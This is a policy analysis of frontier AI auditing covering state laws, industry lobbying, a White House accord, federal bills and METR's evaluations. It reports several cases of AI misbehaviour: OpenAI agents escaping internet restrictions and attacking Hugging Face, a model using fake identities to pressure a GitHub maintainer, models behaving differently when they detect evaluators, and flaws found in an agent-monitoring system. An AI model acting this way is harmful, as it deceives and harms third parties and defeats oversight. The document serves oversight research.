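In supporting California's register, the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy had already argued that demand creates supply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quotes the group's belief that new markets cause "human beings to pivot to fill the void". An April 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) provides some evidence for this. The committee wrote that many AI audit firms already existed, largely because New York City had required audits of hiring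 tools, and named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI as examples.

But checking decision software like this for bias mostly means comparing how it treats different groups of applicants. New York's law also created many more potential customers than Illinois's, which may create fewer than ten. Having so few customers makes the shortage of auditors easier to solve, since the earlier invented figures implied only about 20 full-time auditors for ten developers, but it also makes the market too small to support many specialist firms. Large accounting firms with other income could take on the work more easily than a start-up could.

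AnIntent expects the work to go to the four big accounting firms and to evaluators such as METR, Transluce and AVERI. It writes that neither group has both the audit method and the technical capacity, which matches Homewood and colleagues' ratings. A joint team would have both, and is probably the quickest solution because it relies on people already working in the field instead of a new profession.

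| Needed for the first audits | Who could provide it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with both audit and technical experience | Accounting firms working with evaluation bodies | Whether the evaluators have staff to spare |
| A method | Existing practice for auditing internal controls; standards bodies for the rest | Nobody in Illinois has to write or approve one |
| Safety frameworks clear enough to check | The developers | Whether they will replace vague promises |
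| A way to tell good auditors from bad | California's register; readers of the published reports | Illinois does not require auditors to join a register |

The Illinois law uses the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which comes from financial auditing. NetChoice is right that no equivalent exists for the safety of frontier models, but auditors don't need one to check whether a manager approved a release or whether a safeguard was running. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis quotes guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors that auditors are "not expected to be experts on every audit topic" and may need outside technical help.

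Agreed methods matter more when the auditor has to judge the quality of a developer's tests. The catalyst argument is weakest here, because demand for audits can bring in people without making them agree on a method. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so a firm with an easy method might win more business. AnIntent predicts that the first audit will become the working definition of an acceptable one, which would make the choice of the first auditor important.

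The NYU centre wrote that auditors still had to strengthen their methods and that developers had to publish concrete frameworks, since nobody can meaningfully audit a statement like "we may also solicit external expert input". It suggested that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency could do this before 2028, but the act does not require it to. Its first yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law, is not due until 1 January 2029.

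### California's register of auditors

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, a bill on auditors, in February 2025, a few months before the Assembly committee she chairs added the 2030 audit clause to Scott Wiener's SB 53. Under AB 1405, auditors would have to enrol with the Government Operations Agency and pay a fee before doing work that another California law required. The bill did not itself require anybody to have an audit.

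The agency would publish what each auditor told it: the kinds of AI the auditor was enrolling to audit, any certifications and who granted them, and a description of its procedures. The description had to be detailed enough for an outsider to assess whether the auditor followed accepted industry practice.

Auditors could not have a financial interest in a client beyond their fee. They could not audit a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, or take a job there for 12 months after an audit. People could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. These rules are stricter on independence than the Illinois law, but enrolling would not require a test of skill, so a firm with little experience and a plausible description could join the register.

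Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a Senate committee in July 2025 that the register was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She said it would encourage audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust". The quotations come from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of the hearing, and may not be exact.

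Bennett's objection was reasonable, because a state list can make weak firms look respectable. The bill's supporters could answer that buyers would at least see each auditor's methods and record in one place, and that it is hard to agree on best practice while auditors keep their procedures private.

The trade groups CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and TechCA also wrote in a joint letter that auditors should be certified professionals who are bound by clear standards and face legal consequences for misconduct. They repeated CalChamber's claim that the auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". In 2026 the Assembly committee took the letter as a sign that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may do them and by what standards, rather than a lack of interest.

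On 14 August 2025, a week before its letter on SB 53, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) told the Senate's appropriations committee that it also opposed AB 1405. It wrote that AI auditing lacked standards, resources and "a robust framework for governing the professional conduct of AI auditors", and saw no guarantee that this would change by 2027, when the register was due to open. BSA was mostly thinking of AB 1018 and its audits of decision software.

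AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and record-keeping would have supplied part of the conduct framework that BSA found missing. BSA also complained that AB 1405 and AB 1018 together would bypass international bodies such as ISO and create standards for one state. But AB 1405 required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", which could have included ISO's.

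### SB 813 and the body that would have written standards

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 was meant to provide the standards that the register lacked. The 2025 version would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their models. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would instead have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, with seven members drawn from AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour, accounting and the attorney general's office.

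The commission would have published two sets of standards. Auditors would have used the minimum compliance standards to check whether an AI system met California law. The advanced safety standards were for systems that went well beyond the law, and auditors applying them would have assessed a system's risks and whether its safeguards were adequate. Auditors who proved they could do this could have become "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which the Assembly committee described as "effectively super-auditors".

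CalChamber opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. It wrote that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. It contrasted the commission with established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be binding or go through the state's usual rule-making process.

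This was the competence objection again, aimed at the state as in 2024. It had some merit, because SB 813 covered AI in fields as different as health care and finance. But the seven would have had help. The bill directed them to start from existing standards and convene working groups, and in July the committee proposed making consultation with outside experts compulsory.

TechNet argued that California would add to a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar ones with different assumptions. It also warned of overlap with audits "for frontier AI models" in two other California bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, though the committee describes both as companion chatbot bills.

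On 24 August lawmakers removed the commission and the instructions to write minimum and advanced standards from the bill. The Government Operations Agency would instead decide which organisations qualified as IVOs, and would hold working groups to identify standards that others had written. The amended bill also stated that no company had to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The July text had not required audits either, so this statement mainly addressed worries about future requirements.

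### Who wanted the missing standards written?

The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the amendments the next day, particularly the removal of the commission and the state standards, but it still opposed the bill.

BSA's best criticism concerned the competence of the IVOs. The agency had to consider whether an applicant had sufficient technical expertise, but the bill did not require minimum experience, a record of comparable audits, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. BSA warned that the state might therefore approve organisations of very uneven quality. Adding those requirements would have answered the complaint, but some would have shut out newcomers to a field that already had too few auditors.

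BSA also called the scheme premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed outside audits. A year earlier it had called SB 53's audits premature because there were no uniform standards and few established ways to choose an auditor. Each objection is reasonable by itself, but together they imply that the state should not require audits until it is clear who is qualified to do them, and should not decide who is qualified until it knows which uses need audits.

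Several other groups that cited missing standards or certification also opposed California's attempts to provide them.

| Group | What it said was missing | Auditor register (AB 1405, July 2025) | State standards commission (SB 813, summer 2026) | What it wanted instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Software Alliance | Uniform standards, rules of conduct | Opposed | Opposed, and welcomed its removal | International standards, recognised accreditation, impact assessments |
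| CalChamber | Qualified auditors, objective standards | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Certified professionals, standards from established bodies |
| TechNet | National standards, certification | Opposed | Opposed | Alignment with national and international work |
| CCIA | Certification, licensing, oversight | Opposed | Not on the committee's July list | In Illinois, a feasibility study |
| NetChoice | Auditors, methods, standards | Not on the committee's July list | Not on the committee's July list | In Illinois, a feasibility study |

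This does not prove bad faith, since a company can sincerely want one international standard rather than fifty state ones. ISO can also call on more specialists than a seven-member commission can. BSA noted that a joint committee of ISO and its sister body, the IEC, had already published more than 20 AI standards.

However, if auditors can use those standards, the broader argument that they have nothing to apply is exaggerated. If the standards do not cover this kind of audit, companies and lawmakers need to know who will write ones that do, and when. BSA gave no date. In the meantime, it recommended impact assessments and risk management programmes, which companies can carry out themselves.

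CCIA's position is harder to defend. In June 2026 it asked Illinois to find out whether qualified auditors existed and whether the state needed to license or certify them. But the previous summer it had opposed a register that would have provided a public, though incomplete, record of who the auditors were.

### The laws Newsom signed

Newsom signed both California bills in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 governs how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates the register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

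OpenAI, a BSA member, welcomed the laws that BSA had opposed. It said it would prefer that Congress require independent technical assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expected the laws to lead to "more required or expected audits".

California now has a register of auditors but does not require audits of frontier models. Illinois requires an audit but has no register, so a developer preparing for 2028 could look for its Illinois auditor on California's register, which lists firms' procedures and qualifications. The developer would have to judge for itself whether any of those firms had the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires.

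## Developers accept outside auditors: the White House accord and the federal bills, July to December 2026

On 27 May 2026 Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, told Illinois lawmakers that mandatory outside audits were premature. Seven weeks later the head of Google's AI laboratory proposed that an outside body test frontier models before release. In December Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, twelve months before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

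The developers explained this change by pointing to the dangers of newer models, not by saying that auditors had improved. Several of them had just disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems. The promise is voluntary and lets each company decide who is competent to audit it.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in an essay called *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and would look for signs that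 a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could be required to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States.

The plan addresses each form of the competence objection. Industry would provide most of the money, enough to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for computing power. The body would write the missing test protocols and update them, perhaps every quarter. It would first design tests with the developers' help, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret from the developers, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer.

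Hassabis evidently thought that outsiders could not yet do all this alone, but would be able to with money and practice. NetChoice and CCIA, citing a similar shortage, had asked Illinois only for a feasibility study.

Hassabis did not specify who would decide whether the tests had become "effective and robust", so a company that disliked its results could keep arguing that they had not. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped to have the body running "before year-end".

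Rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The scheme would start with volunteers, which is compatible with Microsoft's 2025 argument in Brussels that outside assessment should be optional. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to set up such a body, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

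Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body, and explained that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. But the SEC's expertise is in securities, so the technical judgement would have to come from the body itself, which would get most of its budget from the companies it tested.

### Evaluators inside the company

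Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to have final authority. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that a "qualified third party" test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), this authority was his main disagreement with Hassabis, since Amodei's agency could block model releases from its first day.

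In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each developer also give a team from an outside body such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. It also outlined a law that would include such evaluators, compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

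An embedded team would do both a compliance audit and much of a capability evaluator's work. It would also have access to people, which Chiodo thinks auditors need most. In the hypothetical hacking test, the developer's team got a model to complete 60 tasks and the outsiders only 20. An embedded team could watch the developer's engineers build their scaffold and use the same one. If the embedded team still scored low, lack of access would be a poor explanation.

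The arrangement makes the evaluators less independent, because they are there at Anthropic's invitation. Amodei compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, but those supervisors answer to the state. Amodei seems to have seen the problem, because he also asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

Amodei's reasons for changing course have little to do with the auditors. In 2024 Anthropic had objected that California's officials had never built a frontier model. In the June essay he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have missed dangers that have since become clear. In September he gave two more reasons for urgency, that AI was now speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company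 Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task.

These are good reasons to want an outside check, but they are not evidence that outsiders can do it well. The methods were still weak that September, when the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) called it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Amodei appears to have believed that waiting for better methods had become more dangerous than using imperfect ones.

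### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the name President Trump now prefers for AI). Their signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should also assess whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make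 sure the company acts on them.

This is roughly how a listed company supervises its accounts, and it suits a compliance audit well. But one of the controls is capability monitoring, and an auditor could check that it is "working" in two ways, either of which would plausibly satisfy the pledge. One auditor might read the hacking test's log and confirm that the team ran it on schedule and sent the score to the board. A more demanding auditor would ask whether the test was good enough to reveal what the model can do, and might rerun it with a better scaffold. An accounting firm could do the first check next month, but the second requires people who know elicitation.

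The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left open the possibility of later laws. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not suggest any members.

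For two months the pledges had no dates. Then, on 3 December, the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
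| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check on compliance | End of January 2027 |

The companies have only 19 working days between the announcement and the deadline to hire evaluators. The EU's code of practice gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. A company that began looking on 4 December would probably hire a firm it already knew. However, the companies signed the pledge in September and may have been looking since then, and Anthropic already had evaluators on site.

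The order of the steps is also odd, much as it was in SB 1047. Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to check. Starting early could help, because the auditor can warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to verify, but an auditor that helps write the standard will later be judging its own work.

Stan points out that the pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, announce it, and receive the first report in 2028 without breaking its promise. The pledge also does not specify what the auditors may see. Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity, because a company can hire an external auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

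A bad report does not necessarily stop a release, and the accord leaves any fixes to the company and its board. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in an interview with Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She meant tools such as measurement standards and a duty to fix whatever the testers find.

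### Doubts about whom to trust

A White House official told Curi in September that the companies have the most expertise in AI, adding that "these people are not 12-year-olds". The official used this point, which is close to the objection that outside auditors lack the necessary skill, to argue that developers should agree among themselves on what they want. Eleven days later, the companies signed a White House accord promising to bring in outside auditors.

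Much of the argument about outside evaluators that month concerned their personal and professional ties. Critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe. Critics also objected to evaluators' ties to the companies they would oversee. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

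The two complaints suggest opposite biases. Someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might judge OpenAI too harshly, while someone whose spouse sits on its foundation's board might judge it too kindly. As Curi reports them, neither complaint is that METR did the investigation badly.

A dispute about whom to trust can still leave too few skilled auditors. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have ties to a developer or to effective altruism. If each political camp rejects the evaluators it distrusts, few may remain. A company could then truthfully say that it found nobody both competent and acceptable, even though competent people had applied.

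The alternatives Curi lists show how hard it is to find an auditor with both qualities. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models. These testers would have experience building frontier models, but as fierce competitors they would have a motive to find fault, or perhaps to go easy on each other in return for the same favour. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients and has fewer obvious ties to the safety movement. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit things like how often a model writes insecure code. That is a real criticism of other evaluators' methods, though Syphard's company sells evaluations itself. One former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, but one person could hardly audit six companies.

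Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". To solve this, she recommends accredited assessments. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited AI assessments, as her article discloses.

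Desai would require assessors to have minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial ties and submit their work to independent review. She would also want readers to know what an assessor had left out, since customers may take a favourable report on a narrow question as approval of the whole system. She accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals can do the whole job, which is consistent with Homewood and colleagues' ratings of the two groups.

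Schellman would gain from such rules, especially if they favoured firms that already hold accreditations over research nonprofits that don't. Her description of the gap is still accurate, but her evidence that the profession can fill it is weaker. She cites decades of standards for auditing accounts, cybersecurity and privacy, and a new product that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These are useful precedents for checking controls, but they do not show that an accredited firm could tell whether an unreleased model would help someone build a biological weapon.

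### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals that would go further than the accord. None is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws such as Illinois's. The proposals differ in where the competent testers would come from.

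Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI backed the bill in September, though it is unclear whether it supports every part of the revised version that Transformer describes. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an embedded evaluator could report what a model does and whether the company had followed its own framework, but would have no federal standard to judge the model against. The bill therefore leaves largely unanswered the objection that auditors lack standards to test against.

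The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This would address the concern about developers choosing and paying their own examiners, and most of NetChoice and CCIA's objections in Illinois to uncertified private auditors would not apply to government staff. OpenAI's 2024 argument against SB 1047, that government had too few experts, would still apply. Britain's AISI suggests that a government can hire enough of them. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, which would give an American agency some time to recruit.

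Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Whoever did the testing, a shortage of competent people at the regulator would delay releases. Under the EU's code, by contrast, a developer that fails to appoint an evaluator can release its model anyway, and the public bears the extra risk. An approval requirement would give developers a strong reason both to want a well-staffed regulator and to press it to approve models quickly.

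The government could also license private auditors. A House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations", a term similar to the one California adopted in SB 813. Amodei's June proposal also allowed for private testers under government supervision. Licensing lets the government remove a bad auditor, which the accord does not, but officials must know enough to decide who deserves a licence.

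Amodei's plans overlap with these proposals, especially in placing evaluators inside companies, although his evaluators would come from bodies like METR and the SAFE AI Act's from the government. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sacks called Amodei's November outline "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would benefit from rules it had helped to write. Like most of the attacks on METR, this charge is about motive.

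Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The EU's AI Act has a similar phrase in its preamble, and Microsoft argued in 2025 that the phrase left the choice to the developer. Companies that sign the Paris Call could interpret its wording the same way.

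### Who decides that an auditor is good enough

The companies have given up the strongest version of the capacity argument, that there are no auditors to hire, which NetChoice made in Illinois. A company that promises to hire an auditor by December 31 must think at least one exists, unless it did not mean the promise seriously. The concession is limited, because six rich companies need only a handful of teams between them and can outbid anyone else, so a smaller developer could still struggle to find an auditor.

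Developers have conceded less about whether outside auditors are competent. A company that privately considered auditors useless could have signed the accord, hired a respectable accounting firm to read its documents, and carried on as before. Anthropic has conceded the most, because it gave outsiders the access an employee has and wants the law to make its competitors do the same.

The argument about standards remains largely unsettled, although different people now make it. Under the accord, the signatories are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If auditors apply those standards, developers will have written the standards for their own audits, as well as chosen and paid the auditors. The board committee provides some protection, because the auditor reports to directors who did not design the controls. That protection would be stronger if the committee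 also chose the auditor, as audit committees do at listed companies.

A mandate, by contrast, lets someone outside the company challenge its choice of auditor. In Illinois, the attorney general could argue that a firm lacks the "demonstrated competence" the law requires, and the EU's AI Office can ask why a developer rejected an applicant. Under the accord, the company decides whether an auditor is good enough, so developers that used to cite the shortage of good auditors as a reason not to have one can now choose a weak one.

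Some evidence should come in January 2027, when each company could publish the name of its auditor, the questions it asked the auditor, the access it granted and the date the report is due. Lawmakers would learn more about the supply of competent auditors from six such notices than they have from either side's letters. They would also learn whether the people the companies hired can test a model or only read the log.

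## What outside evaluators have found, and what has limited them

By the time six developers promised the White House in September 2026 that they would bring in outside auditors, METR staff had been working inside Anthropic for about seven weeks. METR also assessed OpenAI, Google and Meta that year. Reports from METR and other outside evaluators are better evidence about competence than the lobbying letters, because they describe what the evaluators found and what stopped them from finding more. The evaluators mostly seem capable but short of access, time or computing power. Some of their methods are also weak, and better access alone would not fix that.

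Most outside evaluations have been much shallower than METR's. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), evaluators have largely tested models before release through external interfaces, which let them send prompts and read the answers but reveal little about how the developer uses and monitors the model internally. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

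In its longest piece of work at Anthropic, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR called the access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted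 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It mostly analysed the company's data and did little testing of its own.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

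The estimate depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

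METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that some of the credit belongs to the extra computing power. One model he uses is:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

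If AI doubles effective research labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use to test ideas.

METR had called its 80% figure substantially uncertain, so Tadepalli's criticism does not show that METR was careless. The dispute does support the version of the competence objection that concerns standards, because there is no agreed way to divide the credit between AI and computing power. Anthropic's own staff were not much better able to settle the question. METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

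Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

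These redactions make it harder to judge METR's competence, because readers cannot check the central conclusion and a much weaker team could have published a similar-looking report. Readers do know where the gaps are, since METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it.

### A public report and a private one

METR's access also let it check what Anthropic had told the public in its August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

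METR worked through the figures in the private version and found that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

The difference is tiny, and nobody could have said with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two. But the number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

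Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models, so it did not fully concede METR's point.

METR's staff spotted the problem without any elicitation, but an outsider with only the public report could not have done so. They needed the private version, the skill to work out what its figures implied, and the independence to say that the public wording was too reassuring.

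### Weak arguments and faulty safeguards

In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and its coarse questions. It also wrote that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

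Surveying staff takes different skills from training models, and METR had relevant experience. It had run a randomised controlled trial of how AI tools affect experienced programmers' productivity, and its review cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's.

METR was worse at forecasting. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, even though METR had criticized Anthropic for overlooking that possibility.

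METR has also worked inside OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a technical safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

These findings count against the claim that outsiders can't judge a frontier developer's work well enough. Two outside groups found weaknesses in a safeguard that OpenAI's own engineers had built and were relying on. The evidence is limited, because a determined search will find flaws in almost any security system, and OpenAI's staff may already have known about some of these.

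Developers do not always redact so heavily. In a single pilot exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the outside evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. METR could therefore publish most of the information that was important to its conclusions.

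### A government institute's test

Outside testing has limits even at AISI, Britain's well-staffed government institute. During one of its tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub to approve malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed the incident, and AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

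The test showed that the model would deceive a stranger to achieve its goal. But the test was badly contained, because a test of malicious behaviour should not reach a member of the public. If AISI set up the environment, the mistake was probably AISI's. This is the clearest error by an outside evaluator among these cases.

But developers have also failed to contain capable agents, with worse results. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had got round restrictions on internet access during OpenAI's own testing.

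Trouble getting models has also limited AISI's testing. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

### Methods that lag behind the models

A few good reports are not enough to dismiss the competence objection, because METR's staff are probably among the best in the field, and the average auditor under a legal mandate might be much worse.

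Several people in the field also say its methods are falling behind. Krywko reported in September 2026 on a study in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical.

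A model may therefore behave differently in a test than it does with ordinary customers. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being watched. Steinhardt replied that random sampling does not help anyone anticipate future problems.

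This is a weakness, but Transluce's finding is at least as much of a problem for developers. If models behave best with people from AI labs, a developer's own staff may get the least typical results.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR, itself an outside evaluator, describes the model capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of an item on its home page. The benchmarks behind METR's Anthropic estimate are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, so the scores can no longer show much improvement.

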